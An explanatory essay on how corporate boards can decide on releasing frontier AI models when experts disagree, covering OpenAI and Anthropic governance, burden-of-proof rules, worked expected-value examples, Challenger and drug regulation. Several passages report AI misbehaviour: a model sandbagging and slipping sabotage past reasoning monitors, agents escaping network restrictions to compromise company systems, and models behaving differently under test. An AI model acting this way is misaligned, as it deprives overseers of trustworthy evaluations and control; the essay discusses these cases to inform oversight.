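# Decision rules for boards facing unresolved expert disagreement about model danger

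## What a board has to decide when its experts disagree

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities before releasing it. They check, for instance, whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could break into well-defended computer systems on its own. The experts who interpret the results can reach opposite conclusions. A decision rule is a procedure a board of directors uses to choose whether to release the model when the decision is due and the experts still disagree. The board can put the burden of proof on one side, average the experts' estimates, let a single objector block the release, give extra weight to irreversible harm, follow the most worried credible expert, or wait. Whatever it does in that situation is its default rule, even if the rule is unwritten.

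OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous models, defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A director whose career was in law or the army cannot work out alone whether a model could contribute to such harm, and has to rely on experts who may disagree.

### How a dispute reaches the directors

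At OpenAI, staff compile the results of tests for dangerous abilities in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company set in advance as the trigger for stronger protection, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each (refusals, monitoring, access limits, security), how well these work, and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions.

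The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The chief executive appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. People outside the group may therefore not learn of a split among its members unless somebody asks for the papers. OpenAI also states that leadership may decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster", so a worried minority cannot delay a launch by prolonging the discussion.

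The board comes last. Its Safety and Security Committee can look into the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI made this an independent committee of the board, it named as chair Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and as members a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to show how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, gives the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for EU purposes. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so two boards could review the same dispute about a model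 offered in Europe.

Outsiders cannot easily tell who now supplies the expert assessments at the bottom of this chain. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a shorter chain of decision under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* it rewrote in 2026. In the version that took effect on July 8, the company's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues and usually trusted outsiders then criticise. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the plans for release and training.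 They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can call for an outside review of a report and must approve the reviewers. The board and the Trust have to give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose.

Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so a disagreement about a particular release may reach its directors another way. The company must update the board quarterly on staff complaints that someone has broken the policy, and notify it promptly if a complaint proves true and involves a material safety risk. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, which gives them the information to raise objections. At OpenAI, any employee can ask for a summary of the test results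 and the advisory group's recommendation, and can raise a concern about how the company applies its framework.

Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, the chief executive will normally have decided a dispute before it reaches the board, and that decision stands if the directors do nothing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who can recommend a stop from those who can impose one, and adds that control over an irreversible decision exists only if somebody can prevent it beforehand. OpenAI's advisory group can only recommend a stop, but its board can impose one if it hears of the dispute in time. It is less clear that Anthropic's board would hear in time, because it is ordinarily notified after the decision.

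Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Most of the companies kept wide discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and the documents did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written policy is weak evidence of practice, because a company may do more or less than it has promised.

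### Four things experts can disagree about

When experts disagree, directors need to find out what the disagreement is about, because evidence that would settle one kind of dispute won't settle another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus in this field to the speed of technical change, so boards should not count on experts to reach agreement on their own. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the late summer of 2026 provides examples.

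Experts may disagree about what the model can do. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but staff suspected that it might have seen the problems before. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how they built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that set too, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also tested it against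 a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke both. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

More testing can settle a dispute like that, but usually only by showing that the model has the dangerous ability. A model that fails a test may still have it, because users may later find better ways of drawing it out. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

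Experts who agree on a model's abilities may still disagree about how likely harm is. That depends on who would try to misuse the model, how hard they would try, and how quickly defenders would respond, and no benchmark measures any of these. Opinion inside the industry varies widely. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment (whether models behave as their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. His figure concerns AI as a whole and would not transfer to a single release, but it gives some idea of how far apart experts' starting points can be. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the risk tiers it publishes mostly describe what a model can do.

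Experts also dispute whether the safeguards suffice. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model past its restrictions), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One expert will see a large improvement with further layers of protection behind it, while another will worry that an attacker who can try a thousand times could exploit the remaining 8.5%. In another test, OpenAI planted tempting security targets next to very hard tasks to see whether the model would attack them instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of trials and Astra in none. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade the systems that read its written reasoning, it could underperform on purpose without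 detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI answered that these results came largely from tests in which staff had instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. That reply is reasonable, but a worried expert will not accept it, because the tests in which Astra behaved well are weaker evidence if the model can hide what it is doing.

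Finally, people may agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which no experiment can settle. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure, and Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of the documents use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable criteria. The level of harm that counts also varies between documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1bn in losses from one incident, far below the "severe harm" of the company's main policy. Anthropic instead commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, observes that this lets the company signal that risk across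 the industry is unacceptably high and still proceed.

In ordinary risk management, an organisation fixes its criteria for acceptable risk before anyone analyses a particular hazard. Where a company has skipped that step, the argument over acceptable risk tends to come up at launch and to look like a technical one. An expert who finds a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death intolerable will report that the safeguards are "insufficient", and a colleague who could accept the same chance will report that they are fine. The directors should try to separate this dispute from the others. They ought to defer a good deal to people who know more on the first three questions, but an engineer has no special authority on how much danger to impose on the public for the sake of a product, and the directors answer for that choice.

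### Open disputes and the choices they leave

For a board, a dispute is unresolved when more discussion will not settle it before the decision is due. The question of whether Astra was Critical was unresolved on August 7 for any decision due that week, but it was resolved 25 days later. Some questions remain open when the decision is made. OpenAI was still investigating how well it could monitor Astra on the day it released the model.

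OpenAI's actions in the meantime also show most of the choices a board has. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It then combined full and limited release, where limited release means release to selected users or with some functions withheld. The model went out broadly, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. A board can also refuse to release a model. Unlike a delay, a refusal sets no date or test for release, although the difference is less clear in practice. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model whose remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level stays unreleased unless further measures reduce the risk, so the company can revisit its refusal.

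The board's other choice is to halt training, since a model can do damage before it is released. Between May and July 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Refusing to release those agents would not have prevented this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing one form of training for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, at great cost and delay to its research. Its written framework goes further. Once a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

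### Two errors and a worked example

The directors can make two kinds of error. They can hold back a safe model, which is a false alarm, or release a dangerous one, which is a miss. Every rule for handling disagreement trades one error against the other, and the tradeoff is hard to see without numbers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model would bring $2bn in benefits, and that severe harm, if the release led to it, would cost $200bn. That cost is at the lower end of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" and has to stand in for deaths as well as money. If the probability of severe harm is p, release is worth 2 − 200p billion dollars and refusal is worth 0. The two are equal at a break-even probability of 2/200, or 1%. The expected benefit of release exceeds the expected harm only when p is below 1%.

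One group of experts puts p at 0.1%, and the other, equally well qualified, puts it at 5%. Release is worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 if the first group is right and 2 − 10 = −8 if the second is.

The directors do not know which group is right, so they assign a probability w, the board's weight, to the second, more worried group being right. The expected value of release is (1 − w) × 1.8 + w × (−8), which simplifies to 1.8 − 9.8w. It reaches zero when w is 1.8/9.8, or about 18.4%.

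| | First group right (p = 0.1%) | Second group right (p = 5%) | Expected value, given w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +$1.8bn | −$8bn | 1.8 − 9.8w |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A false alarm costs the $1.8bn that the release would have been worth. A miss costs $8bn, more than four times as much, so the threshold for w is far below one half. A director who gives the worried group only a 20% chance of being right should still vote against release, because its expected value is slightly negative (1.8 − 1.96 = −$0.16bn). Release is worth $0.82bn at a weight of 10% and −$3.1bn at 50%. Each percentage point of weight on the worried group lowers the value of release by $98m.

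The −8 is an average that no single release would produce. If the second group is right, 19 in 20 releases cause no severe harm and earn $2bn each, and the other ends in a net loss of $198bn, so most misses will look like successes. False alarms are also hard to recognise, because nobody finds out what an unreleased model would have done. A board therefore cannot expect to learn w from its own record, at least not quickly. This is one reason Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge such decisions by whether the evidence was disclosed and the warnings answered, rather than by the outcome.

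A fifty-fold gap between competent people might come from several smaller disagreements multiplied together. Suppose, as one possible breakdown, that severe harm requires three things: the model has the dangerous ability, somebody makes a serious attempt to use it, and the safeguards fail. The worried group puts these at 50%, 50% and 20%, which multiply to 5%. The calmer group says 20%, 10% and 5%, which multiply to 0.1%. The groups differ by at most a factor of five on any step, so a director who heard them argue about just one might think they were fairly close. Settling one step would not help much. If further tests persuaded the calmer group to accept 50% for ability, its total would rise to 0.25%, still well below the break-even point of 1%. If the worried group accepted 20% instead, its total would fall to 2%, still above break-even. Settling either of the other steps would also leave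 the groups on opposite sides of break-even, except that the worried group would land exactly on 1% if it accepted the calmer group's estimate for a serious attempt.

The directors have to set the break-even probability in this example, and it depends on whose losses they count. Outsiders would bear almost all of the $200bn loss. Suppose the company would go bankrupt after losing $50bn, so it could lose no more than that. A board that counted only the company's losses would have a break-even probability of 4%. With the experts' estimates unchanged, release would be worth $1.95bn on the first group's estimate and −$0.5bn on the second's, and the board would go ahead unless it thought the second group had about an 80% chance of being right. Anthropic takes a position on whose losses count, at least in principle, when it undertakes to weigh the risks of its models against their benefits to the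 world.

A dispute does not matter to the decision when every credible estimate leads to the same choice. Experts who say 0.01% and 0.5% are fifty-fold apart, just as in the example, but both figures are under 1%, so the board can release without finding out who is right. If they say 2% and 10%, it can refuse. Experts who say 0.7% and 1.4% are much closer together but do disagree about the decision. Release is worth +0.6 on one view and −0.8 on the other, so a mistake would lose little by the standards of this case. A board in a hurry would do well to ask its experts first which side of the break-even probability they are on and how far from it, and to leave the rest of the argument alone if they are all on the same side. The check is harder when the board has options besides release and refusal, since two groups who agree that a full release would be wrong may still disagree about a limited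 one.

All of this depends on which estimates the board counts as "credible". In a large company somebody will nearly always put the risk above 1% and somebody else will put it near zero, so every dispute will matter if the board counts every estimate, and none will if it counts only the estimates it finds comfortable. Directors could borrow a test from OpenAI's framework, under which the company tracks a risk closely only if, among other things, someone can identify a causal pathway from the model's abilities to severe harm. An expert who has seen the test results and can lay out such a pathway for the model in question deserves some weight, even if no other expert agrees. The directors themselves have to decide how much, by judging the experts and their reasons.

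## Burden of proof: must the model be shown safe, or shown dangerous?

Once the directors have decided which experts to take seriously, they still need to know what happens if neither group persuades them. Courts handle this problem with two rules. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be for that side to meet its burden. In an American civil case, the claimant usually must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

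A board can require the staff who want to release a model to show that it is safe, or it can require the staff who object to show that it is dangerous ("proceed unless shown harmful"). The effect of this choice depends on the standard of proof. If staff need only show that the model is probably safe or probably dangerous, the two rules give the same answer except in an exact tie. As the standard rises, they give different answers in more cases.

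### What each default costs

In the running example, one group of experts puts the probability of severe harm at 0.1% and the other at 5%, and w is the weight the board gives to the more worried group. The model counts as safe if the calmer group is right, although even that group sees some risk. A board that must be 95% sure the model is safe will release it only if w is at most 5%. A board that blocks only models that are more likely than not dangerous will refuse only if w is above 50%. Since the break-even weight is 18.4%, the first rule wrongly blocks the model when w is between 5% and 18.4%, and the second wrongly releases it when w is between 18.4% and 50%.

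At w = 10% the strict board refuses and forgoes an expected $0.82bn. At w = 40% it refuses again, this time correctly, while the lenient board goes ahead and loses an expected $2.12bn.

| The board's rule | It releases if | It errs if w is between | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release only if 95% sure the model is safe | w is at most 5% | 5% and 18.4% | $1.31bn forgone |
| Release if the expected value is positive | w is below 18.4% | – | – |
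| Refuse only if the model is more likely than not dangerous | w is at most 50% | 18.4% and 50% | $3.1bn lost |
| Refuse only if 95% sure the model is dangerous | w is at most 95% | 18.4% and 95% | $7.5bn lost |

An expected-value rule also sets a burden of proof. If releasing a safe model gains G and releasing a dangerous one loses L, the board should release when w, the probability that the worried group is right, is below G/(G + L), which here is 1.8/9.8. The release team therefore has to make the directors about 82% sure that the calmer group is right. "More likely than not" would be the correct standard only if wrongly releasing the model and wrongly withholding it were equally bad, and for that the worried group's estimate would have to be 1.9% instead of 5%. The 95% standard would be correct if wrongly releasing it were 19 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, which would take an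 estimate of about 18%.

Whether a board should prefer the strict rule or the more lenient "more likely than not" rule depends on the disputes it expects. If every value of w were equally likely, the strict rule would cost an average of $88m per decision and the lenient rule $490m. But if most disputes consisted of one objector with a weak argument, so that w was usually between 5% and 15%, the strict rule would nearly always lead to the wrong decision where the lenient rule would have led to the right one. The case for a strict default is therefore weaker in a company where people raise alarms easily.

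### The arguments for each side

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends "proceed unless shown harmful" under the name permissionless innovation. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. The philosopher Max More takes a similar position in his proactionary principle. He places a high value on the freedom to innovate, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, and says decision-makers should count the opportunities a restriction would destroy along with the harm it would prevent.

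One argument for requiring proof of danger is that directors who fear criticism will refuse releases too often, because people can name the victims of a bad release but can't identify the patient whom an unreleased model would have helped to diagnose. Developers also learn things from real use that no test would have shown them. Delay harms people too in fields like cybersecurity, where OpenAI wants models such as Astra to help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Finally, nobody can prove that a general-purpose system will never contribute to a disaster, so requiring proof of safety could amount to a permanent ban.

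These arguments are good for most products but weaker for a model that might contribute to thousands of deaths, because permissionless innovation relies on people being able to repair the harm afterwards. More's own principle also calls for restrictions in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. Someone who accepts it could consistently oppose safety approvals for ordinary software and still want a strict rule for the rare model that a credible expert thinks has a 5% chance of causing severe harm.

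The main argument for placing the burden of proof on the release team is that the company controls the evidence. It decides which tests to run, how long they last and how much to spend on them. If objectors have to show danger, a company that tests less will find less danger and release more. Requiring the release team to show safety makes a missing test count against release, which gives the people who want the launch a reason to pay for the test. The company also shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt because it collects most of the revenue from a release while outsiders bear most of the risk.

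A strict default makes an objector's task easy, because they only have to maintain doubt. Lawyers partly address this problem by distinguishing the burden of persuasion from the burden of production, a lighter duty to bring enough evidence for the court to consider the claim. A board could use the causal-pathway test as a burden of production. The objector would have to describe a credible route from this model to severe harm, without having to prove that anyone will take it, before the release team had to answer.

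### "Cannot rule out" as a working rule

Anthropic and OpenAI have both required evidence of safety, rather than evidence of danger, when assessing what a model could do. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. It had previously relied on tests specified in advance, but thought these tests might miss new risks.

The rule took effect in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the threshold at issue covered models able to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific education. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. These results did not prove that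 Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that it needed the stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, so it released the model with them and continued evaluating it. The company added that a model's status takes longer to determine the closer it is to a threshold. A rule that required proof of danger would therefore be slowest for models near the threshold, where the decision matters most.

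The release team gave up fairly little by losing the argument. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller models that screen inputs and outputs. These blocked a narrow range of material about weapons, used a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes stopped a legitimate request. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, and it reserved the right to drop the extra measures if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Since a false alarm meant some expense and inconvenience rather than a cancelled product, Anthropic could act on a doubt too weak to justify refusing release.

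Anthropic's 2026 policy assigns the burden of proof less clearly. It recommends that any developer of a dangerous model "make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone. If it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it promises to require such an argument of itself and to delay until it has one. The policy also acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good assessment, and Anthropic would prefer that third parties judge. For now, its own executives decide whether its argument is strong, so the standard of proof remains undefined even where the burden is clear.

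OpenAI applied the same rule to Astra's cyber abilities on August 7, 2026. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work on it that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. It also quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release. If OpenAI had waited until September 1, when it confirmed that Astra was Critical, it would have run a Critical model under weaker controls for 25 days.

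One correct alarm is little evidence that the rule works, and a fair assessment would also count the false alarms. OpenAI treated serious doubt about whether Astra was dangerous as enough reason to act. It then wrote that it believed its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm and that it planned to make the model available soon. A board that applied "cannot rule out" to the safeguards would have asked for more than that belief, since Astra had still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in the company's own jailbreak tests. A company can therefore be very cautious when deciding whether a model needs safeguards and much less cautious when deciding whether those safeguards work. Directors who hear that their company errs on the side of caution should ask whether it does so in both decisions.

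OpenAI's rule for its own training and testing is the most precise of these burden rules. After AI agents in its internal runs compromised outside systems, OpenAI built detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability or above uses tools. Since August 7 it has also covered all tool use by Astra. It uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity uses to run the model.

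The instruction specifies who carries the burden (whoever wants to continue), the standard ("conclusively"), the deadline and the consequence. The standard is very high, but it is justified because a pause is cheap. If pausing a run costs $1m and a real breach would cost $1bn, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a breach exceeds 0.1%, so even a team that is 99% sure of a false positive should pause. The same standard would not suit product launches, where a false alarm costs $1.8bn in the running example.

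### Whether tests can meet the burden

Requiring proof of safety is reasonable only if a release team with a safe model has some chance of providing it. Simple statistics can estimate how much testing that would take. If a model fails a test with probability p on each attempt, it passes n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when n is roughly 3/p, a result known as the rule of three. About 300 trials without a failure therefore support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. If one failure occurs, the first claim requires about 470 trials.

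The burden is heavier than the ease of running three thousand automated trials suggests. The calculated bound on the failure rate holds only if the trials are independent, they resemble what real users and attackers will do, and the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The bound is also per attempt, while the board needs to know the probability of severe harm per release.

A low failure rate per attempt can still mean a high risk over a whole release. An attacker who can try 1,000 times against safeguards that fail 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, and showing that would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe outputs as rare as one in a million, which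 testers who sample ten answers to each prompt would almost never see. The same paper warns that a model's outputs are not always independent. Test questions are not always independent either, since 3,000 rewordings of one request may be closer to one trial than to 3,000.

Tests are many orders of magnitude smaller than real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour if someone repeats it many times, then extrapolating from the most dangerous queries in the sample. With this method, 100 failed jailbreaks might show whether any of 100,000 others would succeed. This improves on counting failures, but the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test questions. The larger set also has to come from the same distribution as the smaller one, so the forecasts don't cover an attacker who invents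 a new kind of jailbreak.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any fixed way of scoring harm, there is a rate of harm below which no feasible number of independent trials can make a clean result informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. If a flaw causes harm once in a million attempts and the company can run only 10,000, a clean result is at least 99% likely whether or not the model has the flaw. A stricter judge who also flags borderline answers can help, because flagged answers become common enough to count. The limit gets tighter if the model detects that it is being tested and uses one strategy for all the tests, since different kinds of evidence then all reflect that strategy and add little to each other.

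Suppose a board starts with w = 50%. If the calmer experts are right, the model will pass every trial of some test, and if the worried experts are right, it will fail 1% of the time. After 300 clean trials, w should fall to about 4.7%, just enough to satisfy a board that wants to be 95% sure. Now suppose that, if the worried experts are right, there is a 30% chance that the model recognises the test and behaves well throughout. The same 300 clean trials then bring w down only to 25%. Even an unlimited number could not bring it below 23%, which is still above the break-even weight of 18.4%, so the board should refuse however much clean testing it sees. This possibility is plausible, because Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when testers pushed it to. To change the board's mind, the release team would need evidence that the model cannot tell tests from real use, or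 safeguards that work even if it can.

### What a safety case adds

Other industries with this problem use more than test counts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case, which originated in safety-critical industries and was first formally introduced in the United Kingdom. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers now write safety cases for healthcare, high-rise buildings and machine learning in cars. Many draw them as diagrams that link each claim to its evidence, and the people responsible keep the document up to date from early development until the system goes out of service. As Ziosi and colleagues note, interest in applying the method to frontier AI has grown in the last few years, and some European Union regulation already requires companies to give their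 reasons for going ahead with a release.

For a board, the main gain is that the argument is split into separate parts. The worried group got its 5% by multiplying 50% for ability, 50% for a serious attempt and 20% for failed safeguards. If the release team accepts the first two figures, it can get below the break-even probability of 1% by showing that the safeguards would fail less than 4% of the time against a serious attempt. By the rule of three, that takes about 75 trials without a safeguard failure. Each trial would have to be a sustained campaign by a capable attacker, and the campaigns would have to differ enough to count as independent, so 75 would be expensive. But the directors would know what they were paying for, and the worried experts could say in advance whether the result would change their minds.

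A safety case also forces its writers to state what they assume. A developer might argue that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, that the surrounding controls would stop it, or that it is aligned and would not try. A Google DeepMind case made the first argument, but according to the 2026 paper *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, it relied on assumptions about oversight and so was arguably an argument about controls. It may therefore no longer hold for a customer who installs the model somewhere with less oversight. The paper reports no known case that rests on alignment and would cover every setting. A board that hears "the model cannot do it" has reason to ask who is watching the model and whether the claim would still hold if they stopped.

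A written safety case can still be wrong. The people who write it usually want the release, and a long document with many boxes and arrows can hide a weak link as easily as expose one. No agreed rule sets how strong the argument must be. Ziosi and colleagues list the consistent use of criteria for acceptable risk among the field's open problems. A safety case is best understood as a way to meet the burden of proof, and the board still has to set the standard of proof.

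### Challenger: a burden that nobody could meet

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Cold stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers did not want to fly below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. NASA managers disputed their reasoning. After a private discussion of about half an hour, Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers and recommended launch. The shuttle broke apart shortly after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

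The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, heard testimony that the burden of proof reversed during the call. Thiokol had always had to satisfy NASA that its rockets were ready. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, testified that on that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He first recommended against launch, then changed his mind because he could not prove that the motor would fail. He said he should have noticed the change but did not. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, also described the reversal.

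Boisjoly's evidence was patchy. The worst leak of hot gas past a seal had occurred on the coldest flight, but another flight had leaked at 75°F, and he could not quantify the danger when NASA asked him to. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, observed that Boisjoly could never have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them did not. The engineers were claiming that the risk had gone up. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) quotes one of them, Brian Russell, as saying it was "impossible to prove that it's unsafe", since that would have meant showing that the seals were going to fail.

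Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch condition on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. But by the rule of three, 24 successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 12%, and none of those launches had been as cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* summarises the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation that each safe return after a repair made the O-ring problem look more like an acceptable risk. An AI company that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe could make the same mistake, particularly if the next model is much more capable than the others.

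There is some dispute about how far NASA intended to shift the burden. Mulloy testified that he would probe the basis of any contractor's recommendation, which is reasonable for a manager. On a separate issue, ice on the launch pad, the Commission concluded that NASA appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe, though the ice did not cause the accident. On the O-rings, it found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer. Whatever anyone intended, hard questioning put the burden of proof on the engineers once they had no answer and the launch went ahead anyway. Directors of an AI company should question a worried expert closely, but they need to know beforehand whether "I can't quantify it" counts for or against release.

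### Drug approval: the price of proving safety

Medicine has used the opposite default for decades, and its record gives some idea of that default's drawbacks. Before 1962 an American manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, repeatedly found the evidence for the sedative thalidomide inadequate and kept the drug off the market. In the meantime, doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that kept a new drug off the market until the agency approved it and required substantial evidence that the drug worked.

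In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure the effects of the 1962 US law that required drugs to be proven effective before sale. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half. He estimated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones, and he compared the net loss to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug spending. Other researchers documented a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached British patients years before American ones. Peltzman also pointed out that thalidomide was a poor argument for the new law, since Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had stopped it under the old one.

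Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but more in the United States, which suggests that the law caused only part of the American decline. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) studied what happened after 1992, when drug companies began to pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. They estimated that quicker access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cost at most 56,000. The burden of proof stayed with the manufacturers throughout. An AI company could likewise shorten the delays caused by a strict default by paying for more testers before it considers relaxing the default.

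The comparison with drugs is imperfect, and the differences mostly favour more caution with AI. Drug trials enrol patients who resemble later patients, and a pill works the same way whether or not it is in a trial, but a model's tests may not resemble its later use, and the model may behave differently when tested. A bad model could also hurt people who never used it, whereas a bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it and their children. But a model has thousands of uses and a drug only one or two, so refusing a model may forgo more benefit than refusing any single medicine.

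Drug researchers have also asked whether every drug should face the same standard of proof. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, disease by disease. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of approval. The paper found that the best figure was about ten times higher for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and hard to treat, and lower than 2.5% for some milder conditions. The same reasoning applies to the board in the example. If the release were worth $8bn instead of $2bn, perhaps because defenders badly needed the model, and the two estimates of harm stayed the same, the break-even weight would rise from 18.4% to about 80%. The directors could then be right to release the model even if they thought the worried group was probably right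 about the danger, provided that they had counted the $200bn honestly and had not inflated the $8bn.

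## Averaging estimates, majority votes and vetoes

A board can combine its experts' views instead of choosing between them. It can average their estimates and compare the result with the break-even probability, or it can have them vote and count the objections. With either method, the directors don't have to say which group they believe, but the averaging formula or voting rule can then determine the outcome.

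### Two averages, two decisions

The linear average is the ordinary mean, (p₁ + p₂)/2. In the running example it is (0.1% + 5%)/2, or 2.55%. That is above the break-even probability of 1%, so the board refuses the release, which would have an expected value of 2 − 5.1 = −$3.1bn.

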